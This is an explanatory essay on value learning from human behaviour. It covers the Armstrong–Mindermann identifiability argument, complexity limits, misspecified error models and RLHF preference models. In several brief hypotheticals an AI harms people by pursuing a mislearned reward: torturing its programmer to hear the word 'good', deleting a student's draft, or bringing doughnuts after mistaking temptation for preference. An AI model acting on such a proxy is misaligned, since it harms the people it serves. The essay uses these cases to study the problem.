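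They argue partly from how detailed human biases are. In experiments on anchoring, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for goods. A planner would have to specify the strength of this effect for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to count the effect as a bias but willingness to pay more for better chocolate as a preference, though both are patterns in what people pay.

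Judgments about rationality also vary with the judge. In a study by Miller, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Some participants changed their minds when Slovic and Tversky argued for one of the answers. Which pair counts as reasonable therefore depends on the judge's culture and history, and a description of the pair has to include that information. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour, and none has won general agreement.

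*Preferences and biases, the information argument* gives a shorter version of the argument. A person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her policy, so the policy alone can't determine them. A commenter objected that behaviour contains a lot of information that has no bearing on preferences. The reply was that "she is always fully rational and does exactly what she wants" explains all of that behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

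A weakness of this argument for the conjecture is that every compatible pair, including the useless ones, contains more information than the policy, because each also specifies one way of producing it. The conjecture depends on whether the shortest program for producing the person's behaviour works through her values and her mistakes. If it does, one can read the correct pair off that program with almost no added complexity, so the pair is among the simplest. The complexity of human biases doesn't count against this possibility, because the policy they help to produce is also complex. The long search for a simple rule is only weak evidence against it, since nobody has had a complete policy or the means to search through all the programs that could generate it.

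But even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity can at best produce a tie between the correct pair and its mirror image. Their complexities still differ by only a few bits, and this part of the argument assumes only a reasonable language.

Having several explanations that fit the same evidence is a bigger problem for value learning than for physics. Physicists manage well enough, even though a "law" that lists everything that ever happens also fits their evidence. If two theories agree about every possible experiment, a physicist can use either. An AI can't do the same with two pairs that agree about everything a person would do, because it maximises only the reward function, and the two reward functions may require opposite actions.

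### Testing the complexity limit against each pair

Best-fit value learning limits only the complexity of the utility function, so it doesn't look for the simplest planner-reward pair. Armstrong and Mindermann mention limits on one part of the pair only briefly, and reject them because the indifferent planner works with the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. They are right that no limit on one part excludes every bad pair, but a limit on the utility function does exclude some of them.

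The table treats the woman's 200 choices as her whole policy and assumes that the policy's shortest description is 149 bits. It leaves out her sister's health and the few bits that each construction adds. Every pair in the table fits her choices perfectly.

| Utility function | Planner | Bits in the function | Bits in the planner | Passes a limit of 40 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, friendship and rest | Pursues them, apart from the ticket habit and other lapses | 40 | 109 | Yes |
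| The negative of all three | Pursues the opposite of what it is given, with the same lapses | 40 | 109 | Yes |
| Zero for everything | Repeats her choices | 0 | 149 | Yes |
| Any other 40-bit function | Repeats her choices | 40 | 149 | Yes |
| One point for each choice that matches hers | Greedy | 149 | 0 | No |
| Minus one point for each choice that matches hers | Anti-greedy | 149 | 0 | No |

The limit excludes the greedy pair because her policy takes far more bits to describe than her values do. This is plausibly true of real people too, since a policy covers every sentence a person would say in every conversation, and most of that depends more on what she knows than on what she wants.

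However, the goal "do what she would do" needs at most as many bits as a person's values and her planner combined, because the two together generate her policy. If she maximised her values perfectly, her planner would be a short search program, and the goal would take barely more bits than the values themselves. A complexity limit with a little slack would allow it. This would do little harm, since copying a perfect maximiser is a good way to serve her. Copying would do more harm if the person's errors were serious but simple to describe, as with a man who ignores everything that will happen after next week.

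The effect of the limit also depends on what the function may refer to. If the limit counts only the bits added to the AI's model of the world, and that model already predicts the woman accurately, the function can reward "whatever she would do" by pointing to the prediction. That might take a dozen bits, fewer than describing her values would. The same short references that make a concept like friendship easy to describe would therefore bring back the greedy pair, unless the builder forbids the function to consult predictions of the person.

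A limit on length cannot exclude the negated function without also excluding the real one, because both have the same number of bits. An AI that maximised the negated function would leave the woman poor, friendless and exhausted.

The indifferent planner is just as hard to exclude. With this planner, all of the about one trillion 40-bit functions fit perfectly. If a builder required the function to be exactly as complex as human values, she would eliminate the zero function but none of that trillion, and her behaviour would have no influence on which one the AI received.

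One could also limit the planner's complexity. A limit of 109 bits would admit the correct planner and exclude the one that stores all 149 bits of her policy. But an incorrect pair can still meet both limits by splitting the information between the planner and the utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a planner that behaves like the indifferent planner in some situations and like the greedy planner in the rest. More generally, a planner could store 109 bits of the program for her policy and read the other 40 from the utility function, which would then hold a fragment of code instead of anything she values. This pair would fit her behaviour perfectly. The correct planner and the correct values must together contain enough information to generate the policy, so limits loose enough to admit them also admit a mixture of this kind.

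Fixing the planner beforehand removes these pairs. Suppose the program must use the noisily rational model, in which people are more likely to choose better options. The negated function then fits badly, because it predicts that the woman will usually choose the options she usually avoids. Fixing the planner also rules out the indifferent planner and any planner that has part of her policy built in. So in best-fit value learning, the error model determines whether choosing an option counts as evidence for or against her valuing it, while the complexity limit determines only how detailed the utility function can be. Her behaviour can't justify the choice of error model, because the other planners in the table reproduce every choice she made.

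### The box labelled "utility function"

Christiano had raised a similar problem in April 2015, in a comment exchange with Jacob Cannell under Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015), a post about whether an AI would form the same concepts as people. Cannell proposed training a large model on human behaviour and defining the AI's utility function as the component of that model that best explains what people do. He thought a few hundred lines of code could specify the structure, given unlimited computing power and complete data.

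Christiano doubted that the component would contain values. He expected that in a model of a person as rational behaviour plus noise, the noise would be as complex as the brain. To predict what a person won't have time to think about, for instance, the noise model has to describe how she thinks. Once the noise model contains most of the description, choosing the model that predicts best is no longer a way to find values. The utility function might be a convenient rule for explaining a small part of her behaviour.

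Cannell replied that with nearly unlimited data, the few bits of structure he imposed on the model wouldn't matter. Christiano answered that this was his point. A builder can label part of the model "utility function", but training improves only the predictions, so that part will end up doing whatever makes them more efficient. In his example, the utility function uses an accurate model of the person to predict what she will do, then rewards that action. This is the greedy pair, which Armstrong and Mindermann later used in their proof.

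Cannell then wrote out the equations for an agent that plans ahead. Its value for taking action *a* in state *s* is

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s′) + g · V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s′*, P is the agent's model of the world, *V* is the value of continuing from *s′*, and *g* discounts the future. He saw that P and *R* multiply each other, so each can take over the other's role, and he agreed that the model needed more structure. The commuter who wrongly believes that the lake road is quicker shows the same ambiguity on a small scale, because her false belief can do the work of a liking for lakes.

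Cannell's second version drew on neuroscience. The cortex does most of the brain's modelling of the world, and its rough size is known, so the program could limit its world model to that size. It could also train the world model separately at first, on data that include situations in which nobody acts, so that the model would have to learn how the world works before it saw any choices. Christiano objected that a reward for doing what the person is predicted to do would still fit much better than any account of her as a perfect planner, since she isn't one. Cannell thought that his second version dealt with this, partly because a limited model would also reproduce the limits of human reasoning. But he came to suspect that the full approach would require researchers to reverse engineer the brain.

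Training the world model separately works well for half of the problem, because a model that has learned how stones fall and traffic moves has little room to encode a person's tastes. But separate training doesn't stop her mistakes from being encoded in the reward function. Under the conditions above, a complexity limit on the reward function can keep some of them out, so Cannell's restriction and the best-fit limit would work better together than either would alone. Neither determines whether a regular habit is part of her values or part of the way she plans.

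Cannell and Christiano came closer to agreement about Atari games. Cannell suggested inferring a reward function from expert players and training an agent on it. He hoped that the inferred reward would match the game's score and that the agent would then play better than the experts. Christiano agreed that this would probably beat plain imitation. But he expected that, with unlimited data and detailed enough descriptions of the game, existing methods would converge on the expert's most common action in each situation. To exceed the expert, the program must favour simple rewards strongly and give little weight to the record of the expert's play, so that it treats a missed shot as a mistake instead of something the expert wanted.

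This is a point in favour of a fixed limit, which would still exclude most of the regular misses however long the record grew. A fixed limit works for Atari because the builder knows that a game score is short to describe and can check whether the agent has found it. Nobody can check the result that way for human values.

### Requiring people to be good at getting what they want

Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair compatible if it reproduces the person's behaviour. Several commenters under Armstrong's post thought this condition too weak. One proposed also requiring that *R* be simple and that the person's behaviour achieve much more of *R* than random behaviour would.

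These two requirements eliminate every useless pair in the table. No behaviour scores better than chance on a function that is zero everywhere, and the woman's choices score much worse than chance on the negative of her values. Her behaviour will rarely beat chance on an arbitrary function paired with the indifferent planner. The greedy pair easily passes the competence test, but its reward function is too complex. Kosoy's PreDCA formula combines the same two requirements in a single score, which is a good reason to prefer it to a measure of fit alone.

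The commenter noticed that the new rule tends to find instrumental goals, which people pursue for the sake of something else. Money is a likely example, because a function that rewards money is very short and people acquire far more of it than they would by acting randomly, whatever they want it for.

Another commenter objected that the assumption of competence could be false. Human actions may be making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, through effects that nobody yet understands. An AI that assumed people were good at getting what they want would conclude that they wanted that future. The reply was that people may already be making such a future more likely by trying to build advanced AI.

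One commenter sketched a score with four parts. The planner and reward function together should predict what people do and don't do; the reward function alone should assign high reward to what they do and low reward to what they don't; and both the planner and the reward function should be simple. The second part rules out the zero function and the negated one, but it also makes it harder to classify anything people do regularly as a mistake. Each time the woman buys a ticket, a function that rewards tickets gains points. Assuming that people are competent helps get the direction of their values right, but it gives little help in recognising a competent person's bad habits as mistakes.

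### Showing the program examples of motives

People could tell the program which parts of human behaviour express values. A builder might train a model to predict people without dividing the model into a planner and a reward function, then label cases in which someone wants a walk, wants company or is only acting out of habit. From enough labels, the program could form a rough concept of wanting, with some unclear cases. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the labels add information that the policy doesn't contain.

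Armstrong and a commenter on his post disagreed about how many labels it would take to identify the right reward function. The commenter had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than to stab themselves, and argued that this one example was enough to reject the negated reward function. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad candidate is easy to reject, but answered that a great many others are simpler than the right one, and that someone who keeps adding examples until only the right function is left has in effect written it by hand. The commenter replied that each test eliminates large groups of bad functions at once.

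Both have a point. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most one bit, so 40 well-chosen labels could in principle identify one function among the roughly trillion that take 40 bits to describe. If human values take millions of bits, the number of labels needed rises in proportion, unless the program starts with good guesses about what people are like. But an AI can be safe without the exact function, because some errors matter far more than others.

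The program could also learn the wrong meaning of "good" from the labels. Houshalter, a commenter under Sotala's post, asked what would stop an AI from learning that "good" means whatever makes its programmer say "good", and torturing the programmer to hear the word. Kyre replied that the training examples would include pictures of torture labelled "bad", and that a large and varied set would make the alternative meanings so contrived that the intended one was the simplest. But "whatever the labeller would call good" fits every label exactly, including those the labeller got wrong. This is the greedy pair with labels in place of actions, and an AI that can already predict the labeller needs few bits to express it.

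Labels are most useful where people agree, as they do about the knife. A labeller who has never enjoyed daydreaming about the Saturday draw will probably call buying the lottery tickets a mistake, but one who has may call it a pleasure.

### Looking inside the brain

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, so another reply is to examine how they reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as though he has that pair. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a large sum, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact negatives of each other in this hand.

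Anyone who could read the steps in Alice's thinking would know what she wanted. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

But reading them requires knowing that a quantity in her head stands for the chance of winning. In a computer program, a variable's name may reveal this, although the name could be misleading, and brains have no such labels. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without another function that takes a snapshot of the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. The button-pressing agent supports his guess, because an observer with its full program still can't tell what it wants.

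Christiano also told Cannell that he would be very surprised if some separate part of the brain held a human utility function. Brain data can still exclude many pairs. A scan that shows a woman weighing options before she decides is evidence against a planner that ignores them. A scan that shows no sign of her expecting pleasure when she buys tickets is some evidence of habit. But both inferences depend on the assumption that weighing options or expecting pleasure has something to do with what she values.

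### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They concern which reward functions are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't establish them. The competence requirement, the labels and the interpretation of brain data all depend on such assumptions. So does the noisily rational model, which assumes that whatever people choose more often is better for them.

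People infer one another's wishes every day, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to humans too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions of this kind that they didn't learn from observation. An AI with the same assumptions would presumably reach similar judgments. A commenter under Armstrong's post wrote that society depends on people's ability to infer one another's wishes, and another replied that it works mostly within groups of similar people. The disagreements between Americans and Indians in Miller's study suggest the same. Someone who built people's assumptions into an AI would therefore still have to choose whose to use where they differ.

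How much must be assumed is open to dispute. A single statement, such as "people are usually better than chance at getting what they want", is enough to reject the mirror image. But each further distinction between a value and a mistake may need its own premise, and Armstrong treats defining them as a long and complicated research programme. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests a short cut: telling an AI that already understands human concepts to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. According to a reply in the comments, this wouldn't yield the right assumptions as it stands, but should come closer than other approaches. That research covers the overweighting of small probabilities, so it would at least give the AI a reason to suspect that buying the lottery tickets was a mistake.

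A detailed account of human error is risky because it is also a list of ways to manipulate people. *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) summarises an argument developed with Rebecca Gorman that, at every level of power and alignment, it is better for an AI to learn preferences labelled as preferences than biases labelled as biases. Learning preferences rather than biases is difficult in best-fit value learning, because the program can identify a preference only by assuming something about the biases.

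## How much does a wrong model of human error distort the result?

Any model of human error that a builder can write down will be wrong somewhere. An error model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters describes the person correctly. More data can't fix this, because it only raises the probability the program assigns to the best of its wrong descriptions. The builder needs to know whether a slightly wrong error model leads to a slightly wrong utility function or to a useless one.

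### A doughnut on the way to the café

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, yet take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting describes this by dividing the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *kd*. With *k* = 1, tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 today, so the person prefers the $100. When the choice is a month away, the $100 is worth $3.23 and the $110 is worth $3.44, so she prefers the $110. Someone who discounts by the same factor each day never changes her mind like this, because each extra day of waiting reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion.

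*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a woman walking to lunch. She takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but turns off just before it and eats at a doughnut shop. The shop has another branch nearer to where she started, so she would have gone there if she had wanted doughnuts all along.

Suppose the nearer branch is three minutes from her starting point, the second branch is four minutes away and the café is six. She discounts hyperbolically by the minute, with *k* = 1, and the doughnut makes her feel worse a minute after she eats it.

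| | Points on eating | Points a minute later | Total | Value when she sets out | Value at the second shop's door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 10 | −4 | 6 | 1.7 (nearer branch) | 8 |
| Café meal | 6 | 10 | 16 | 2.1 | 4.5 |

She sets out for the café because at that point it is worth 2.1 to her and the shop only 1.7. At the shop door she gives in, because the shop is now worth 8 and the café 4.5. Economists call her a naive discounter because she didn't foresee this change. A sophisticated discounter with the same tastes would foresee it and take a path that avoids the shop. If that path is a minute longer, the café is worth 1.9 when she sets out, which is still more than the shop's 1.7.

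A program that assumes consistent choices can't represent any of this. It can infer that she likes the café best and stopped for doughnuts by mistake, or that she likes doughnuts best and walked past the nearer branch by mistake. If she gives in on most days, the second explanation fits better. The program then mistakes temptation for a preference, and an AI that acted on the result would bring her doughnuts.

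### When the kind of bias is known

The program that Evans and colleagues built allows for temptation. Its model assumes that the woman either chooses consistently or discounts hyperbolically (naively or with foresight), and that she may have false beliefs about which places are open. The researchers don't specify which of these is true or how strongly she discounts. The program uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each combination of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random noise, given the path she took.

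The walk that ends at the second doughnut shop leads the program to infer that she is either very erratic or a naive discounter. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have resisted the doughnut. Evans and colleagues also gave the program three walks, two ending in doughnuts and one taking the long way round to the café. It put the probability that she prefers the café at 59 per cent. A version without inconsistent discounting inferred that she prefers doughnuts, and had to treat the detour as noise.

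They compared the program with people's judgments. Of 50 participants who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from an even split. Two other experiments support the program better. In one, 120 participants saw the walker go to the café twice, then gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the other, participants who knew nothing about the walker's past wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds were also the three most probable according to the program, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation in both cases.

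These experiments show that the program draws roughly the same conclusions from behaviour as people do. Those conclusions may still be wrong, and Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgment. The program also treats the undiscounted total as what the woman really wants. This is a normative assumption, because it favours what she wanted when she set out over what she wanted at the door.

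A 2017 essay by Steinhardt and Evans shows how a program can become overconfident when its model of human error omits the relevant bias. In their example, a student has nine days to finish a tedious paper and writes it on the last day. One program models her choices as consistent apart from some noise, and another allows for hyperbolic discounting. A consistent person would write the paper on the first day or never, so after six days of delay the first program assigns a probability close to 1 to her not caring about it. When she writes it on the ninth day, this program infers that all her choices were very noisy, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to about where it started. The second program never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

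Wrong assumptions about what a person knows cause similar errors. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes he knew the opening hours may infer that he likes walking. If someone keeps forgetting his password, a program that doesn't model forgetting may infer that he enjoys resetting it.

A program that allows for bias can still assume the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A program that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing late at night for its own sake, and an AI might then delete his draft so that he could write it again.

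If an observer knows a person's bias, her behaviour can reveal more about what she values than it would if she were rational. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example with two rewards and a hole that an agent might fall into. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its move reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so its move reveals which one that is.

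### Learning the bias from the behaviour

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a person's biases instead of having a builder specify them. They had to add assumptions, because any reward function can fit any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. They then tried two ways to rule out the explanation that she was trying to get the opposite of what she actually wanted and failing. They either told the program what she wanted in some of the tasks, or started it with a near-perfect planner that it adjusted to fit her behaviour.

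Shah and colleagues simulated the demonstrators, so they knew the true rewards. The demonstrators moved around mazes of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven squares. One planned optimally. The others discounted hyperbolically with or without foresight, looked only a few steps ahead, or were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each also had a version with random noise, making twelve in all. Shah and colleagues represented the planner as a neural network and fitted it to 8,000 demonstrations. They then let an agent plan with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the achievable true reward it earned.

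| The program's planner | Average share of achievable reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

Learning the bias therefore gained 7 to 10 percentage points over the noisily rational model. It also lost some of the reward, because the network only approximates planning. With the optimal demonstrator, a program that used exact planning recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, while the learned planners recovered less than 90 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit, and that builders would need to combine learning with what psychologists already know about biases.

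The exact planner, which assumed nearly optimal choices, earned 87 to 99 per cent of the reward with the five demonstrators that were biased but noiseless. It earned only 8.7 per cent with a demonstrator that had no bias but chose with random noise. In these mazes, a wrong assumption about noise did far more damage than a wrong assumption about bias. Shah and colleagues suspect that bias did little harm because a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square has shown the program where it is, and the agent needs to know little else. Human life differs from these mazes because it has no single best state to reach.

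The last row of the table shows that a program can predict behaviour well and still learn a worthless reward function. The program with neither kind of help predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves in new mazes better than any other version, with 72.4 per cent correct, against 63.6 per cent for the version that started near optimal. But its reward function earned the same 2.6 per cent with all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the function held no information about what any of them wanted and that everything the program had learned was in the planner.

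### Which errors leave the answer intact?

A few simulated biases can't represent every way in which a person might err. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically which errors a program can make and still be sure of a correct result, given unlimited data. Let *f* be the planner that the program assumes and *g* the one that the person actually uses. The program observes the behaviour g(R₂) and infers a reward function R₁ that would produce the same behaviour under *f*. It tolerates the error if

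f(R₁) = g(R₂) always implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires the two functions to have the same best policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters whenever the AI can't carry out the best policy and has to choose another.

A program that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error by either standard. By the weaker standard, the noisily rational model tolerates any planner that, in every situation, takes each action at least occasionally and the best one most often. Within that limit, a person's error rate may vary from day to day, and her mistakes may follow any pattern.

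By the stricter standard, an error in the noisily rational model is harmless only if it is confined to the value of β, the number that measures how carefully the person chooses. Suppose a woman likes the café best, then the noodle shop, then the doughnut shop, but often forgets that the noodle shop exists, so she goes to the café most often and the noodle shop least. The program correctly ranks the café first but ranks doughnuts above noodles, so the AI will bring her doughnuts when the café is closed.

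The weaker guarantee resembles Apesteguia and Ballester's condition for their swaps index, that people choose the better of two options more often than the worse one. A regular mistake, such as buying lottery tickets at the till, violates both, because the most frequent action isn't the best one. The noisily rational model can therefore handle many kinds of occasional error, but not habitual mistakes.

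None of the standard models tolerates any error in the discount factor or in the program's beliefs about what each action leads to, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate noted that this result depends on requiring the best policies to be exactly right. They presumed that a nearly right discount factor would lead to a nearly right inferred function.

### How a tiny error can change everything

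In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that a small error in the model of human behaviour can greatly distort the inferred reward function. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where two functions that rank all policies alike are at distance 0 and a function and its negative are at distance 1. They prove that if the program's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred function and the true one can be 0.5 or more. They describe functions that far apart as nearly unrelated.

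The proof uses a way of changing rewards without changing behaviour, called potential shaping. Give every state *s* a number Φ(s), and let

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor and *s′* is the next state. Suppose the program assumes γ = 0.98, and let Φ be 1,000 on the commuter's lake road and 0 everywhere else. Under R′, she gains 980 extra points when she turns onto the lake road and loses 1,000 when she leaves it one step later. Discounted by 0.98, that loss also counts as 980, so the two cancel. R and R′ predict the same behaviour, and the program has no reason to prefer one to the other.

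But if her real discount factor is 0.99, the loss counts as 990, and every trip along the lake carries a 10-point penalty unrelated to what she wants. An AI that planned with R′ and the correct factor would avoid the lake unless it was worth more than 10 points to her. Since Φ can be as large as we like, the false penalty can outweigh all her real preferences even if the two factors differ only in the tenth decimal place.

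Errors about the world work the same way. Suppose a program estimates a ticket's chance of winning at one in a hundred. By that estimate, adding 9,900 points for winning and subtracting 100 for losing would leave the ticket's average value unchanged. If the real chance is two in a hundred, the same changes raise each ticket's average value by 100 points.

Both examples need large rewards that the person doesn't really have. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such functions from the search, as long as the builder doesn't also exclude the true one. The complexity limit in best-fit value learning restricts the search, but "1,000 points for the lake road" is short, so the limit does little to exclude it. A preference for small rewards would probably work better.

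The other main result concerns errors in the observed behaviour itself. If a planner changes smoothly as the reward function changes, as the noisily rational one does, then small changes in behaviour can turn the inferred function into nearly its opposite. A commuter who takes the lake road on 51 mornings in 100 behaves much like one who takes it on 49, yet a program would infer that the first prefers the lake and the second the motorway. The distance measure doesn't account for how much is at stake, and a person who is close to indifferent loses little if the AI gets her preference backwards. The error would matter if she chose almost at random for a reason other than indifference, such as never having thought about the question.

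### Do real errors behave like the worst case?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They began with their own worst case, for actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any record of behaviour, they constructed an imaginary person whose choice probabilities are as close as we like to the program's model, but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. The construction raises the probability of exactly the recorded actions without changing the probability of almost identical ones. Unlike any real driver, such a person might be very likely to turn the wheel by 10 degrees and very unlikely to turn it by 10.001.

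They then ruled out such people by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, a larger reward for chocolate won't make her switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average divergence between the model and the person.

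The divergence measures how badly the model's probabilities predict the person's choices, and *c* is larger when the assumption holds more strongly. Improving the error model therefore lowers the upper bound on the error in the reward function.

For a person who is more short-sighted than the model assumes, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

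where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and actual discount factors. This is proportional to the error in the discount factor, but the numbers can be enormous. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 500. A model that simply gave each of the five actions an equal chance would have a divergence of at most 1.6. So the formula guarantees that the error vanishes as the model approaches the truth, but says very little about a model that is merely good.

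Their experiments are better evidence for optimism. In simulated mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program then inferred the pad's position from these flights. As its model changed from a near-perfect pilot towards a realistic one, the error in the inferred position shrank steadily. However, the program had only one unknown number to find, and the researchers made the model more realistic by mixing in an imitation of the same ten people, which nobody could do when inferring a person's values as a whole.

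Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues set up the problem. Hong and colleagues measure error by the squared distance between the numbers that define two reward functions. A function can therefore be far from its double, which expresses the same preferences, and a function with values near zero is close to its negative, which expresses the opposite ones. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits best, which rules out cases where functions that differ by potential shaping fit equally well. They leave open how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge much of this, and give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

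The two sets of theorems are compatible, because one describes what could happen and the other what happens on average under favourable assumptions. They don't establish whether ordinary human errors can do as much harm as contrived ones. Steinhardt and Evans give a realistic example in which a small flaw in the correct explanation makes a badly wrong one fit better. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A program that infers that she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A program that correctly infers her goal could be right every day, but if it is slightly wrong about how she pursues that goal and mispredicts two days, it is right on only 98.

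One reply, which Steinhardt and Evans call reasonable, is that a detailed enough record would favour the true explanation, because people who enjoy a task do it differently from people who are working towards a goal. But they point to a discouraging precedent. Linguists expected models that represent the tree structure of sentences to predict words better than models that mostly ignore it, but the simpler models predicted better. Internet services also have short snapshots of many people more often than long records of one person, and a snapshot of someone studying doesn't show the exam they take later.

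In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to people who are still learning to act well. They consider two kinds of learner. In one, the average loss from not following the best strategy shrinks towards zero. In the other, the learner's behaviour gradually becomes that of a noisily rational person. They prove guarantees for several methods of inferring preferences in some of these settings, and show that no guarantee is possible in others. So even mistakes that disappear with practice can prevent a program from reliably inferring preferences. Neither kind of learner represents someone with a lifelong harmful habit.

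### What people compare when they give feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a narrow form of best-fit value learning. People compare pairs of a language model's outputs, and developers fit a reward function to these comparisons and train the model to score highly on it. This method also needs a model of human error.

The usual account of human preferences applies the noisily rational model to total reward, so the chance that a person prefers one fragment of behaviour to another depends only on the difference between the fragments' total rewards.

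*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead judge a clip of behaviour by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best the agent could have done from the same starting point. For example, suppose a robot is looking for the way out of a building and loses 1 point for each step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the exit, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0, and the second has a regret of 4, because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. With β set to 1, the regret model predicts that about 98 per cent of people will prefer the first clip, which seems closer to what people would choose.

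According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), regret also fitted a dataset of real human preferences better than total reward did, and produced reward functions that matched human preferences more closely. Most developers still use total reward because it is simpler to fit.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what a program learns if it assumes people judge by total reward when they judge by regret. The program learns each action's advantage, which is 0 for the best available action and negative for any other. In the robot's building, a step towards the exit gets 0 and a step away gets −2. With these numbers, the total-reward model fits people's comparisons perfectly, so the fit doesn't reveal that the assumption is wrong.

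An AI that maximised this function in the same building would still walk to the exit, since any other step loses points. But if somebody opened a second exit just behind the robot, it should go there under the true reward function, because every step loses a point. The fitted function would still subtract 2 points for each step in that direction. It encodes the best route through the old building rather than the reason for taking it, so it loses the main advantage that a utility function has over imitation.

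*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that the predominant method of fine-tuning language models with human feedback can follow from assuming that people judge either total reward or regret. A developer can therefore train a model successfully without knowing which one people were judging, or whether the fitted function would still make sense in a new situation.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* also approaches misspecification from the opposite direction, by trying to bring people's judgments closer to the model that the program assumes. This could work well for paid raters who compare outputs on a screen. It doesn't help with records of everyday behaviour, because people don't make everyday choices with an error model in mind.

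### Tolerable and intolerable errors

A builder can use these results to sort errors by what they leave intact. Every row of the table except the last assumes that the program uses the noisily rational model.

| What the builder gets wrong | What happens to the fitted function |
|---|---|
| How carefully the person chooses overall (β) | It still ranks everything correctly |
| The pattern of occasional slips | The best option stays first, but the order of the others may be wrong |
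| The discount factor or the effects of actions, slightly | It was nearly right in simple tests, but no guarantee holds without limits on the rewards |
| Whether people compare total reward or regret | It works in familiar situations and can fail in new ones |
| A regular habit or temptation | The mistake becomes a value |
| The planner, left entirely free | It can be worthless even when the predictions are excellent |

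The first two rows are tolerable for most purposes. The third is a reasonable risk when the AI's task is narrow and someone can check the result. A builder can't accept the last two, and measuring β more precisely would be wasted effort while they remain.

A regular temptation is easier to detect if the record includes choices made at different distances from it. If a program assumes that people choose consistently, data from another thousand lunchtime walks past the doughnut shop would only reinforce its mistaken conclusion. A few lunches ordered the day before, far from the shop, would be evidence against that conclusion.

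## How can the function be extended to outcomes that behaviour never reveals?

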